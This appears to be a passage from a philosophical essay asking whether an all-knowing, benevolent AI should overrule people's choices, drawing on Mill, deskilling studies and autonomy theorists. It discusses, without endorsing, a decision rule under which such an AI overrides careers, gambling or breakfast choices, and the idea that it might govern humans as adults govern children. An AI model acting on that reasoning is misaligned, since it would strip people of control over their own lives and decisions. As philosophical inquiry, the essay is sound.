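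*Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), a trial with undergraduates, suggests the opposite. Students learned about an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay on it under supervision, some with AI and some without. Those with AI then scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on a test they took unaided, enough to lift an average student to about the 61st percentile. The gain was still there a week later. Students with AI had spent less of their time drafting and more of it reading and looking things up.

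That shift in time may explain why AI helped these students and not the programmers. The AI took over the drafting, which left the students more time for the topic they were tested on. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, it took over working through errors, which was how the programmers did most of their learning. If so, the effect on people's abilities depends on whether the AI does the part of the work that would have trained them. But a week is a short time. *ChatGPT as cognitive crutch*, Barcaui's randomised trial with 120 undergraduates, found that those who had studied with ChatGPT did worse on a surprise test after 45 days.

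Averages over many studies don't settle whether AI helps or harms learning. *Are We Overestimating the Power of Generative AI?*, a meta-analysis of 56 studies, presented in 2026, reports a large benefit of about 0.69 standard deviations. *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* pools 67 meta-analyses and finds strong signs that favourable results were more likely to be published. Correcting for this cuts the average benefit to about 0.2, and the effect in any new study could plausibly be anything from very harmful to very helpful, so the average is a poor guide to any particular way of using AI.

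### Doctors who already had the skill

Failing to learn Trio is different from losing a skill one already has. The best-known evidence that AI can cause such a loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four Polish centres introduced one in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date, so their doctors still did some examinations without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared 795 unaided examinations from the three months before the AI was introduced with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of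 about a fifth.

Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the markings become less attentive without them. The fall remained after they adjusted for the patients' age and sex. But other things also changed in those months. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more people off their waiting lists and did nearly twice as many examinations as before. The heavier workload might well have led doctors to miss more.

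Even with the AI switched on, the detection rate was 25.3%, lower than the doctors had managed without AI a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have overstated the AI's benefit by comparing it with doctors it had already made worse. But the later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would explain some of the apparent loss of skill.

In June 2026, a Norwegian trial gave a more reassuring result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The experienced doctors found a polyp at least five millimetres across in 28.3% of examinations before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. The less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9%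 to 39.5% with the AI, then fell to 36.3%. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their first, so they had neither lost nor gained skill from months of seeing polyps pointed out to them.

The Polish and Norwegian results can both be right, because the Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues, one of whom also co-wrote the Polish study, suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone. Their trial could have missed a modest effect, because it had no comparison group that never used AI and some of the less experienced doctors did only a handful of examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on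 that study, calls the finding reassuring.

Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning and classed the Polish finding as a signal, meaning an effect suggested by a single study or a weak design that needs proper testing. That seems right. A skill that depends on attention may weaken while an AI shares the work, but nobody has shown that an experienced professional loses it permanently.

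### Giving up sooner

Mill's list of faculties includes firmness and self-control, which belong to a person's general judgment more than to any one job. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) tried to measure something like firmness in three randomised experiments with 1,222 adults recruited online. Participants in the AI groups had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction experiments, it already had the solution to every problem, so participants could type "answer?" to get it. The researchers then removed the assistant and set three more problems, which participants could solve or skip.

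| Task | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, with a test beforehand | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The result in the top row is probably too large. Liu and colleagues dropped people who solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those in the AI group who had copied its answers. In the second experiment they fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap in the share of problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance, but it appeared again in the reading experiment.

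In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the 77% in the group without AI. People who had the AI but said they never used it solved 89%, although both they and the group without AI had done the practice problems on their own. The people who ignored the AI must therefore have differed from the average participant in some way that the short test beforehand did not detect. The same could be true of those who asked for answers, so asking for answers may not explain all of their lower score.

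The experiments with fractions come closest here to testing guidance from an all-knowing AI, because the assistant had the correct solutions. Its users still did worse afterwards, which supports Mill's view that people can lose something by following right guidance. It is less clear what these users lost. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take, and that people who never struggle do not find out what they are capable of. The participants had also missed ten minutes' practice at fractions, and they earned the same whether they solved a problem or skipped it. Some may have resented losing the assistant. The tests came immediately, so nobody knows whether the effect lasts even a day.

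Evidence of a wider decline in judgment is weaker still. Shen and Tamkin mention surveys in which heavy users of AI show poorer critical thinking, but they point out that such surveys cannot establish the cause. People who dislike thinking hard may be more likely to use AI heavily.

None of these experiments tests Mill's prediction that few people will take the trouble to think when their thinking can have no practical use. To test it, researchers could give two groups the same problem and promise to act on only one group's answers.

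### Who would lose most

If Mill is right that abilities improve only with use, people who enjoy thinking should lose less than people who don't, because they will keep thinking anyway. In *AI and Individuality*, the economist Cyril Hédoin conjectures that this could produce a "cognitive aristocracy", in which a minority would use AI to extend their own thinking while many others would let their ability to argue and form their own convictions decline. He regards this inequality as more serious than any difference in income, since these abilities make someone an individual in Mill's sense. He worries more about schoolchildren who have not yet formed the habit of thinking hard than about academics like himself, who may end up with a slightly shallower grasp of more subjects.

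Hédoin accepts that the drawbacks of a new technology are easier to describe in advance than its benefits, and he recommends low confidence in any prediction, including his own. The experiments fit his conjecture in one respect, because people who used AI to understand something generally did better than people who used it to get the thing done. But they don't show that a gifted or hard-working minority pulls ahead. Liu and colleagues found no significant difference beforehand between people who went on to ask for answers and those who asked for hints. In an earlier version of their paper, Contractor and Reyes report that the gains from AI went mainly to students in the middle of the range.

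If some people lose more ability than others, the problem of the daughter and her lazy brother arises again. Stephen would want the AI to direct the brother. Mill could answer that the people who are losing their abilities most need practice. Who is right depends on whether those people would practise if the AI left them alone, and the programmers who used AI against instructions are weak evidence for Stephen's view.

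### If the AI never fails

The best-supported finding is that people often don't learn a skill when an AI does the part of the work that would have taught it to them. This alarms researchers mostly because AI is unreliable. Shen and Tamkin care about finding faults in code because somebody has to check what the AI writes. The Polish result is worrying because a doctor working while the AI is off could miss an adenoma, and the patient could die of it.

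An all-knowing AI that was always available would remove these worries. Nobody would need to check its code, and no patient would need a doctor who could work without it. A programmer who loved programming would still have reason to regret not learning Trio properly, but she could ask the AI to let her learn it without help.

A decline in general judgment would be different, because if deliberating is part of what makes a life go well, as the perfectionist holds, then losing the ability to do it is bad for a person however good the AI's decisions are. But there is less evidence for this loss than for the others, which is a problem for Mill. Nobody has spent twenty years following people who let an AI choose their professions, friends and homes, and experiments with fractions are a poor substitute for such a study.

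A Millian can argue from the learning experiments that if people who copy the answers to fractions problems learn less about fractions, a daughter who accepts someone else's choice of profession probably learns less about weighing one kind of life against another. This is plausible for a twenty-year-old with very little practice. It is much less plausible for a sixty-year-old who has made such decisions all her life, because there is little evidence that established skills decay. The experiments give most support to protecting people who are still learning, although Mill's principle covers adults and excludes children. However, adults are also beginners at decisions they haven't faced before, such as how to care for a parent who no longer recognises them.

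## Why a life might be better for being one's own

A sixty-year-old with nothing left to learn from making decisions might still want to make them. Mill appears to defend that wish in the third chapter of *On Liberty*. He writes that if a person has a tolerable amount of common sense and experience, their own way of arranging their life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is "the best in itself".

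"His own mode" could mean the way of life that suits him (fit) or the one he chose (authorship). The claim about fit is that people differ, so no single pattern of life will be good for all of them. The claim about authorship is that a life is better for a person because it follows from their own choices. Fit and authorship usually go together, since people who choose for themselves tend to look for something that suits them. But a man can choose a life that suits him badly, and someone else can choose one for him that suits him well.

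### The coat and the tailor

Mill next compares a life to a coat or a pair of boots. He says a man cannot get either to fit him unless somebody makes them to his measure or he has a whole warehouse to choose from, and that a life is no easier to fit. Different people also need different moral conditions, just as different plants need different climates. These comparisons are all about fit. Even the words "not because it is the best in itself" could be about fit, because a size nine boot is not the best boot in itself but only the best for a man with size nine feet.

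Mill may have meant more than fit. Earlier in the chapter, he complains that most people hardly recognise individual spontaneity as having "any intrinsic worth". But he doesn't explain why choosing a life would make it better if someone else could have arranged exactly the same one.

In a free society, people try things until they find a life that fits them, which is sensible when nobody can tell in advance what will fit. An all-knowing AI could tell, and it would also know which choices would be uncomfortable at first but suit the person later. So the claim about fit, like Mill's complaint that a custom may not suit a person, is no argument against letting such an AI arrange people's lives, and may even be an argument for it. But however well the AI arranged a person's life, it could not make it true that the person had chosen it.

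The philosopher David Enoch draws a similar distinction between two values that people call autonomy. Nonalienation is roughly about whether a life fits the person's own deepest commitments, and sovereignty is about who decides how the life goes. The tailor could secure nonalienation for everyone while leaving them no sovereignty. Enoch thinks an autonomous life is, other things being equal, better precisely because it is autonomous.

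### Two engineers

Suppose Nora spends a year weighing medicine against structural engineering and chooses engineering. The AI assigns Edith to structural engineering at the same age and closes every other profession to her. For the next forty years they design the same sorts of bridges, earn the same money and enjoy their work equally. Edith has had plenty of practice making other decisions, so her faculties are as well developed as Nora's, and she never resents the assignment. Has Nora's life gone better than Edith's in any way?

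Whether a life is better for being one's own is a separate question from whether the AI wronged Edith. In *Value Theory*, Hurka (2014) distinguishes the theory of the right, which is about whether actions are right or wrong, from the theory of value, which is about what is good in itself. Someone could hold that the AI had no right to close the other professions and still think Edith's life is as good as Nora's. Mill's case rests on well-being, so it succeeds only if Nora is better off.

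### Being part author

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gave the best-known modern account of authorship in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986). He describes an autonomous person as part author of their own life, and autonomy as an "ideal of self-creation" (quoted by the philosopher Ben Colburn). People are only part authors because luck and other people always shape much of how a life goes.

Raz thinks that being part author of one's life requires suitable mental abilities, an adequate range of options, and independence from other people's coercion and manipulation. He illustrates the need for options with a man who has fallen into a pit. The man has enough food and can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his ear, but he decides nothing that matters. Raz also imagines a woman alone on an island with a fierce animal that never stops hunting her. Her decisions matter enormously,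 but she can think about nothing except staying alive. Edith's situation is much more pleasant than either, but she had neither options nor independence in choosing a profession.

In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall considers a case closer to Edith's, in which someone has hardly any significant options and no control over their life, but is lucky enough to lead largely the kind of life they want. Wall thinks that anyone who finds this life deficient must accept that there is more to living on one's own terms than being satisfied. He treats autonomy as one good among several and calls its value "adverbial", meaning that it lies in how a person pursues other things. Nora, for example, set out to build bridges, not to be autonomous, but she built them on her own terms.

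Wall also argues that authorship has to continue through a life. He notes that Mill describes polygamous marriage among the Mormons as chaining women, even though Mill accepts that they enter it freely. Wall reconciles these views by distinguishing an autonomous life from a life that someone once chose autonomously. If, at twenty, Nora had handed all her later decisions to the AI, she would have chosen her life but stopped being its author. Some binding commitments are still compatible with authorship. An ordinary marriage, for example, closes off some options but leaves enough for an autonomous life.

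None of this requires the AI to leave every option open. Raz holds that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so the AI could remove worthless options without making people less the authors of their lives, if enough good ones were left. Wall disagrees in part, because he thinks some people need access to bad options. He also doubts that the difference between being limited by another person and being limited by circumstance matters as much as people suppose. If Edith had grown up in a valley with one employer, she would have had no more choice of profession than the AI gave her. On this view, an AI that opened ten professions to the people in that valley would make them more fully the authors of their lives.

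### The options Nora turned down

In an earlier article, *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), Hurka offered an explanation of why it should matter to Nora's life that she could have been a doctor, even though she never became one. He argues that being an agent means intentionally making things true about the world. When Nora picks engineering out of ten professions, she makes it true that she is an engineer and also that she isn't a doctor, a teacher or a baker. Edith isn't a doctor either, but that is the AI's doing. So Nora is responsible for more of the facts about her life, and if agency is good in itself, her life contains more of that good.

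This is at least a definite answer, and it doesn't depend on how either woman feels. But it seems to make the value of a choice depend on how many things a person rejects. If the AI had offered Nora an eleventh career sorting gravel by colour, she would have turned that down too, and it is hard to believe that doing so would have made her life better. Hurka could say that turning down a serious rival counts for much more, but then his explanation would no longer be only about how many facts she determined.

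Gustafsson (2020) raises a more general difficulty in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*. He sets out five conditions that he thinks should hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and argues that they lead to a paradox. One condition is that a set of options offers some valuable freedom if rational people could differ about which option is best. His argument is about the value of having options, so a defender of authorship could concede that options have no value in themselves and still hold that it is good to have chosen one's own life.

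### Whether endorsement is enough

Ronald Dworkin, another legal philosopher, thought that running people's lives for them would often fail to make those lives better. In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), he argues that nothing improves a person's life unless that person endorses it. The love of many people does not improve the life of a misanthrope who considers it worthless. A government also does not improve an unbeliever's life by forcing him to pray, even if prayer is a very good thing.

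A clumsy guardian might assign people lives that they never come to endorse, but an all-knowing AI could assign lives that they would. Dworkin anticipated something similar, and denied that an endorsement counts if the means of producing it made the person less able to reflect on the change. So the AI can't drug Edith into liking engineering. But suppose it leaves her mind alone, and at thirty she thinks the matter through as freely as Nora would and is glad. Edith then meets Dworkin's condition without ever having chosen, so endorsement can't be the difference between the two women.

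Dworkin also compares living well to performing skilfully in response to a challenge, and working out what sort of life to lead might be part of that challenge. Gwen Bradford holds in *Achievement* (2015) that an achievement is a difficult process in which a person competently brings something about, and that the difficulty is a large part of what makes it valuable, because overcoming it exercises the will. Edith's bridges are as hard to design as Nora's, so the assignment did not make her work less of an achievement. But Nora also spent a hard year finding the right profession, which might count as a further achievement, and Edith has no equivalent.

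That explains only some of the appeal of authorship. If Nora had known since she was ten that she wanted to build bridges, choosing engineering would have taken no effort and been no achievement, but it would still have been her choice. And since Bradford explains the value of achievement by the exercise of a human capacity, her account is closer to Mill's argument about faculties.

### Machines that live for us

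Robert Nozick's experience machine, from *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), is the usual argument that more matters in a life than how it feels. A person floats in a tank while the machine gives them any experiences they like, such as writing a great novel or making a friend, and they believe it is all really happening. Nozick expected his readers to refuse to plug in, because they want to do things and not just feel as if they are doing them.

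People's refusal to plug into Robert Nozick's experience machine may show less than he thought. In a 2010 study, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to suppose that they were already in such a machine and asked whether they would like to leave. Roughly half preferred to stay, which suggests that some people refuse to plug in because they are attached to the life they have.

The experience machine is also a poor test of authorship. The person in the tank chose their experiences in advance but lacks a real life, whereas Edith has a real life but had no choice. Nozick's less famous "result machine" is more relevant. It would produce in the world whatever results a person would have produced, so the bridges would be real and stand where Nora would have put them. Nozick was most disturbed that such machines would live our lives for us.

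An AI that made every decision and did all the work would be much like the result machine. Edith's AI made only one decision, and she did forty years of work. People who think the decision was an important part of living her life will say the AI lived that part for her. Others will say her work on the bridges was the important part, and that she missed none of it.

### What people give up to keep a decision

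Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, measured how much people want to decide for themselves, apart from what they expect to gain by it. This is difficult, since people usually keep a decision because they expect to make it better than anyone else would.

Their experiment separated these motives in two steps. In the first, participants worked in pairs on a project, and one member of each pair could either keep control of it or hand it to the other. Whoever had control also chose how much costly effort to put in, and more effort raised the chance of success. The member who started with control stated the minimum effort their partner would have to make for them to hand it over. At that minimum, keeping control and giving it up should have been equally attractive to them. Each option was also a gamble with known payments and known odds. In the second step,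 Bartling and colleagues had the same people value those gambles as plain lotteries, with no decision attached.

Someone who cared only about the payments would have valued the two lotteries equally. On average, participants valued the one that came from handing over control 16.7% more, which means they kept the decision until giving it up was worth that much more to them. A large majority showed some preference for keeping the decision.

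This is good evidence that people want control for its own sake, at least over modest sums in a laboratory, but much weaker evidence that control is good for them. People can want things that are bad for them, as the diabetic man wants his biscuits. Mill might have given the result more weight, because his argument in *Utilitarianism* that happiness is desirable relies partly on the premise that everyone desires it. But as Brink points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mill accepts that people can also desire money or power for its own sake. A miser first wants money for what it buys and ends up wanting it for itself. People may similarly have learned to want control because it usually benefits them, and go on wanting it when it doesn't.

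The participants were also choosing not to let another person decide, someone whose interests could conflict with theirs. Some of them may have disliked depending on that person. They might mind depending on an AI with no interests of its own either less or more, and the experiment can't show which. If a good life consists in getting what one wants, control is good for anyone who wants it, but this would not make it good for Edith, who doesn't mind lacking it.

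### Conly's case for results

The philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that autonomy is "not all that valuable" and is often not worth what people lose by making their own mistakes. She would ban cigarettes and limit how much debt people can take on. She would grab the arm of a man about to drink antifreeze that he believed was a sports drink, and she thinks many ordinary choices involve errors just as serious. She judges an intervention by whether it does more good than harm, counting the psychological burden on the people it restricts.

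Conly argues that treating liberty as good in itself would not rescue Mill's argument. A paternalist can value liberty too, and may have to restrict it in one case so that a person has more of it overall, as with a smoker who would otherwise die at fifty-five. That seems right as far as it goes. If authorship is one good among others, the AI has to count it, but this does not settle how much weight it should have against better results.

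Conly is most persuasive about the means people choose. Her paternalism is supposed to help them reach goals they already have. Most smokers want to be healthy, and a man who can't buy cigarettes is no less the author of his life in any way he is likely to care about. Nora's choice between medicine and engineering is different because she was partly deciding what her goals would be. Telling her that she was going about it badly is not a complete answer when she is still working out what she is trying to do.

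Another of Conly's arguments is more awkward for Mill. Mill assumed that people would develop in their own ways if others left them alone, but Conly thinks that people conform without any pressure. She cites an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room estimated how far a light had moved. They adjusted their estimates to match a group's and kept to the group's answer when he later tested them alone. If Conly is right, the realistic alternative to Edith's assigned career is often one copied from the neighbours, and someone who copies a career is not much of an author either. This is a reason to doubt that leaving people alone is enough to make them authors of their lives, but it doesn't make Edith the author of hers.

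### If authorship counts only when people feel it

A hedonist thinks pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and so would say that Nora and Edith, who enjoyed their lives equally, did equally well. On this view, authorship is good only for the satisfaction people get from it. The AI could supply that satisfaction by letting Edith believe she had chosen.

Wall describes a similar case, in which someone deliberates over what seem to be several options and picks the best, which was in fact the only one available. When they find out, they judge that their choice lacked something significant. The hedonist can reply that the harm began with the discovery, and that an all-knowing AI would make sure Edith never found out. Many people will find that answer chilling, perhaps out of habit, because those who deceive us usually want something from us and the AI does not.

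Someone who isn't a hedonist can still side with Edith. In *Outsourcing Self-Government* (2010), Mikhail Valdman asked what people would lose by leaving their decisions to experts who would act on their clients' values, and doubted that running one's own life is valuable for its own sake. Edith can also point out that nobody chooses their parents or first language, and hardly anyone thinks a life is worse for that. Authorship can't matter equally in every part of life, and its defenders have to explain why it matters for a profession, as it does for a marriage, when it doesn't for a first language.

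Strong intuitions about either woman are hard to trust. Real people in assigned careers often resent them or are poorly suited to them, and readers who feel sorry for Edith may be thinking of those people despite what the example stipulates. Readers who feel nothing may be focusing on her forty happy years and forgetting that she had no alternative. The comparison supports only the modest claim that many people, on reflection, would prefer Nora's life and can give a reason that isn't about results.

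Some choices may also have no best answer for the AI to know. Wall borrows from Nozick's later work the idea that there may be no single correct ranking of the valuable things a life can contain. Relieving patients and building a bridge that stands for a century may each be worth a career, without one being worth more than the other or the two being exactly equal. An all-knowing AI would then know everything about Nora's two possible lives, including that neither was better. It could still choose one for her by tossing a coin, but this would only save her a year of deliberation. If she was willing to spend that year deciding, even a small value in authorship would be reason enough to leave the choice to her.

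## Whether an AI that values choice would still overrule people

Most choices have a best answer, and an all-knowing AI can tell how much better it is than the alternatives. The AI also knows how much choosing for oneself is worth, so it can count that value alongside health, money and enjoyment, and interfere only when that still does more good than leaving the person alone. This is the best reply a guardian can make to Mill, because the guardian can accept everything he says about individuality and still interfere.

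### Counting the value of choice

The reply amounts to a rule that the AI overrules the person when G is greater than E + A. G is how much better the AI's option would turn out than the one the person would choose after hearing the AI's best advice, counting any annoyance the interference causes but not the value of choosing. E is the value of the exercise the person's faculties get from making the choice, and A is the value of being its author.

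| Choice | G | E | A | E + A | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A career | 10 | 8 | 7 | 15 | Leaves her alone |
| Gambling away a home | 60 | 8 | 7 | 15 | Overrules him |
| Breakfast | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Overrules her |

Suppose Nora wants to be an engineer and the AI knows that she would do better as a doctor. An AI that ignored the value of choosing would send her to medical school. An AI that values choice leaves her alone, because she would lose more by not deciding for herself than she would gain from medicine. Now suppose a gambler is about to stake his house on a card game that he will lose. Even if we generously assume that his E and A are as high as Nora's, he has so much to lose that the AI stops him, as many people would want it to.

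The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has a unit for the value of authorship, but Nora's freedom to choose depends on them. If medicine were better for her by 16 instead of 10, the AI would overrule her too.

Under the rule, the AI should practise successful paternalism and no other kind. On Brink's reading of Mill, E is often high and few interventions pass the test, but the AI may still carry out those few.

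### The trouble with breakfast

Nora wants a pastry, and the AI knows that porridge would leave her very slightly better off, even allowing for her irritation. Choosing a pastry teaches her nothing and hardly shapes her life, so the AI takes the pastry away. The rule lets the AI interfere because the choice is trivial. This looks wrong, since most people would say that something so trivial is none of the AI's business.

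One remedy is to require a minimum level of harm before the AI overrides a choice. Pope (2002), in *A Definition and Defense of Hard Paternalism*, defends overriding even substantially autonomous choices, but one of his conditions is that the person would otherwise suffer significant harm. One pastry would not meet that condition, but Nora has breakfast every day. If her daily losses of 0.5 simply add up, she loses about 180 over a year, four times the net loss of 45 that the AI spares the gambler. An AI that cared only about her good could treat the year's breakfasts as one decision about her diet, and the harm from that decision might well meet the minimum.

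Grouping the breakfasts together also changes what she loses by not choosing, because deciding what to eat all year is a bigger part of running her life than deciding what to eat on Tuesday.

### When small takeovers add up

The fewer decisions a person makes for herself, the more valuable it is for her to exercise her faculties in each one. Losing the practice of making one decision matters little to someone who makes all her others, but a great deal to someone who has only three left.

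Suppose Nora has twenty decisions to make, and in each the AI's option is better by 5 after subtracting the value of authorship. When the AI takes over the first decision, she loses 1 in value from exercising her judgment. She loses 2 more with the second, 3 more with the third, and so on. If the AI assessed each decision as if Nora would still make the other nineteen, it would count a gain of 5 and a loss of 1 every time, and would take over all twenty. Nora would gain 100 in total but lose 210.

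Human paternalists could easily make this mistake. One government department bans her cigarettes, another chooses her pension, her employer stocks the canteen with salad, and nobody keeps track of the total. An all-knowing AI would keep track, so it would take over four decisions, for a gain of 20 and a loss of 10, and stop at the fifth, where the loss would equal the gain.

The usual argument for a firm rule against paternalism relies on mistakes like this. *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that if paternalism nearly always does more harm than good and we can't tell the exceptions from the rest, then anyone who chooses rules by their consequences should ban it rather than judge case by case. An all-knowing AI can recognise the exceptions, so this argument gives it no reason to adopt a ban.

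Mill also cannot justify the ban by calling it a right. In *Utilitarianism* he says that to have a right is to have something that society ought to defend. As Brink points out, the only reason Mill gives for defending it is "general utility".

A firm rule might still do some good that case-by-case judgment can't. A man who knows the AI will stop him from gambling away his house doesn't need to think hard before he plays cards. If everyone relied on the AI like this, people would get less practice in choosing, even from the decisions it left alone. The AI would take that loss into account, and it might find that promising never to interfere did more good than all the interventions it gave up. It would then follow Mill's principle for reasons similar to Mill's. But this would depend on how people behaved, and the AI would have no reason to make the promise to people who stayed careful anyway.

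### Free not to be free

When Mill explains why a person may not sell himself into slavery, he first says that a man's voluntary choice is evidence that what he chooses is desirable to him, or at least endurable. An all-knowing AI would not need this evidence. But Mill adds that freedom cannot require "that he should be free not to be free".

Brink reads this as protecting the person's future choices, and calls such interference "autonomy-enhancing". On his reading, Mill is not letting a large G outweigh E and A. Suppose a man who sells himself into slavery would have a kind master and live more comfortably than he does now, so that G favours the sale. Mill would still forbid it, because the man would use his freedom once and then lose it for life. A gambler who loses his house can still decide what to do next, so Mill's exception does not permit the AI to stop him.

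The exception is hard to keep that narrow. Mill says his reasons are "evidently of far wider application", though he thinks the necessities of life limit them. Gerald Dworkin observes in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that the same reasoning could justify keeping people from drugs that destroy the mind. A smoker who dies at fifty-five and a mountaineer who falls to his death at thirty also lose decades of choices. Mill could distinguish a contract whose whole purpose is to give up freedom from an activity that might happen to cut a life short. But if the AI knows the mountaineer will fall, someone who judges by consequences has trouble explaining why that difference should matter.

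### Children and colonial subjects

Mill's other exceptions are children, who still need others to take care of them, and the peoples he called barbarians. He writes that in "backward states of society" the race itself may count as under age, and that despotism is legitimate there if it aims to improve the people and succeeds.

This is a defence of colonial rule. Mill had worked for thirty-five years for the East India Company, which governed much of India until 1858. He lets rulers judge whether the people they rule are fit for freedom, although the rulers benefit from answering no. Akbar, one of the two despots he names, is also a poor example. He was a sixteenth-century Mughal emperor who held debates at his court between scholars of different religions, so at least some of his subjects were evidently capable of discussion.

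An all-knowing, benevolent AI could ask whether humans stand to it as children stand to adults. It would not profit from the answer, so it could ask more honestly than the East India Company did. *Epistocratic Paternalism*, a chapter on political rule by the wise, gives some reason to think humans would stand in that relation to a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. It argues that knowing better is not enough to justify taking charge, but that a large enough gap in competence plausibly is, and that this may be part of why adults can govern children. The gap between Nora and an all-knowing AI is surely larger than the gap between Nora and a six-year-old.

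The philosopher Daniel Wikler has made a similar argument about people. He thinks a majority who had enhanced their intelligence could justifiably restrict everyone else's liberties, just as ordinary adults now restrict the liberties of people they consider incompetent. In the title of his chapter, which *Enhancement and Civic Virtue* cites, he asks whether civil liberties "presuppose roughly equal mental ability".

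If the standard of competence is relative, people lose their freedom when someone much wiser comes along, whereas an absolute standard lets anyone with enough ability keep it. Mill's test is whether people can improve through "free and equal discussion". This is an absolute standard, since he treats that ability as a stage that a society reaches once. An absolute standard also seems right for children, because children shipwrecked without any adults would still be children even if they were the cleverest people on the island. By the same reasoning, an adult would still count as an adult after somebody switched on a superintelligence.

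The word "equal" might be a problem, because if the AI could talk anyone into anything, a conversation with it would hardly be a discussion between equals. But Nora could still learn from discussions with other people, which is all Mill's criterion requires.

Anyone who favours an absolute standard has to explain where the line falls. Den Hartogh (2015), in *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, considers drawing it at the point where we have more reason to trust a person's view of her own interests than to trust ours. That line would depend on who the guardian is, and every human being would fall below it if the guardian were an all-knowing AI. Den Hartogh rejects this line, partly because self-government is valuable in itself. He thinks we should weigh a person's abilities, the risks and her autonomy together, which is close to the rule about G, E and A. He also challenges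 Mill and Feinberg to explain why, if self-government is all that counts, they would ever deny it to someone who values it and can make a choice, such as a woman with dementia who wants to cook her own meals.

One of Mill's reasons for protecting people's choices is that choosing develops their judgment. That reason no longer applies to a woman who can no longer learn from discussion. But this only partly explains whose choices Mill would protect, because he would not let a bright ten-year-old gamble with her inheritance, even though she learns a great deal from discussion. For children he relies on a different test, whether they still need others to look after them. Adults who had relied on an AI for decades might come to need looking after too, and would then lose Mill's protection.

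Guardianship over children is also temporary. Parents govern a child so that she can eventually do without them, and Mill accepted despotism only as a means of improving the people under it. Humans would presumably never know as much as an all-knowing AI, so if it governed them because it knew more, its rule would never end.

### Sovereignty over oneself

Joel Feinberg (1926–2004), an American legal philosopher, would not have let the AI make this calculation. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg gives every competent adult a right of sovereignty over their own life. Even a man who rashly endangers his life must be the one to decide what happens to it, because "it belongs to him and to no one else". Feinberg's argument doesn't depend on the man judging well or benefiting from the decision, so it is just as strong against an all-knowing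 AI as against a busybody. It also rightly leaves the choice of pastry at breakfast to Nora, however little she gains from choosing.

Feinberg protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and he sets a higher standard when the harm would be greater or harder to undo. Ignorance of an important fact makes a choice less voluntary. An all-knowing AI would know important facts that each of us doesn't, but it could remedy our ignorance by telling us those facts instead of overruling us. In Mill's example, we may stop a man from stepping onto an unsafe bridge if he doesn't know about the danger. On Feinberg's view, once he knows, we must let him cross if he still wants to.

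The AI could likewise tell the gambler that he will lose his house on the fourth hand. If he played anyway, he would be giving his house away rather than gambling, and we would suspect a compulsion. The hard case is a sober man who asks the AI not to tell him the result because it would spoil the evening. He has chosen not to know, so Feinberg would presumably have to let him lose the house.

Arneson calls an absolute ban of this kind "fanaticism". A seat-belt law and a theocracy that prescribes nearly everything a person does both infringe the right against paternalism, but the theocracy takes away far more self-direction. Arneson thinks we should infringe the right when the infringement is slight and would do the person enormous good. He contrasts the absolute right with a weak one, which other moral reasons can outweigh.

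A weak right would add a fourth number, R, to the rule, so that the AI overrules people only when G is greater than E + A + R. If R is at least 0.5 and less than 45, the AI lets Nora keep her career and her pastry but still stops the gambler. But this works only if R is about as large for breakfast as it is for serious decisions. If slight infringements matter only slightly, as Arneson thinks, R may be close to zero for breakfast, in which case the AI would again overrule Nora's choice of pastry.

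R also differs in kind from the other numbers because it stands for a claim Nora has against the AI, not for something that makes her life go better. An AI that wanted only what was good for people would leave R out, so its makers would have to give it respect for rights as well as benevolence.

Arneson notes that Feinberg's right lets people sign away some or all of their future freedom. Nora could therefore use her sovereignty to hand every later decision to the AI permanently, but Mill's argument about slavery would forbid this.

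### Disrespect for a person's judgment

The philosophers Seana Shiffrin and Jonathan Quong object to the paternalist's attitude. On Shiffrin's account, a paternalist takes over a decision that properly belongs to someone else because the paternalist thinks their own judgment is better. Quong thinks a paternalist treats an adult as unable to pursue their own good effectively, and so denies their status as a free and equal citizen. Cholbi (2016) attributes to both the view that paternalism fails to respect a person's rational will.

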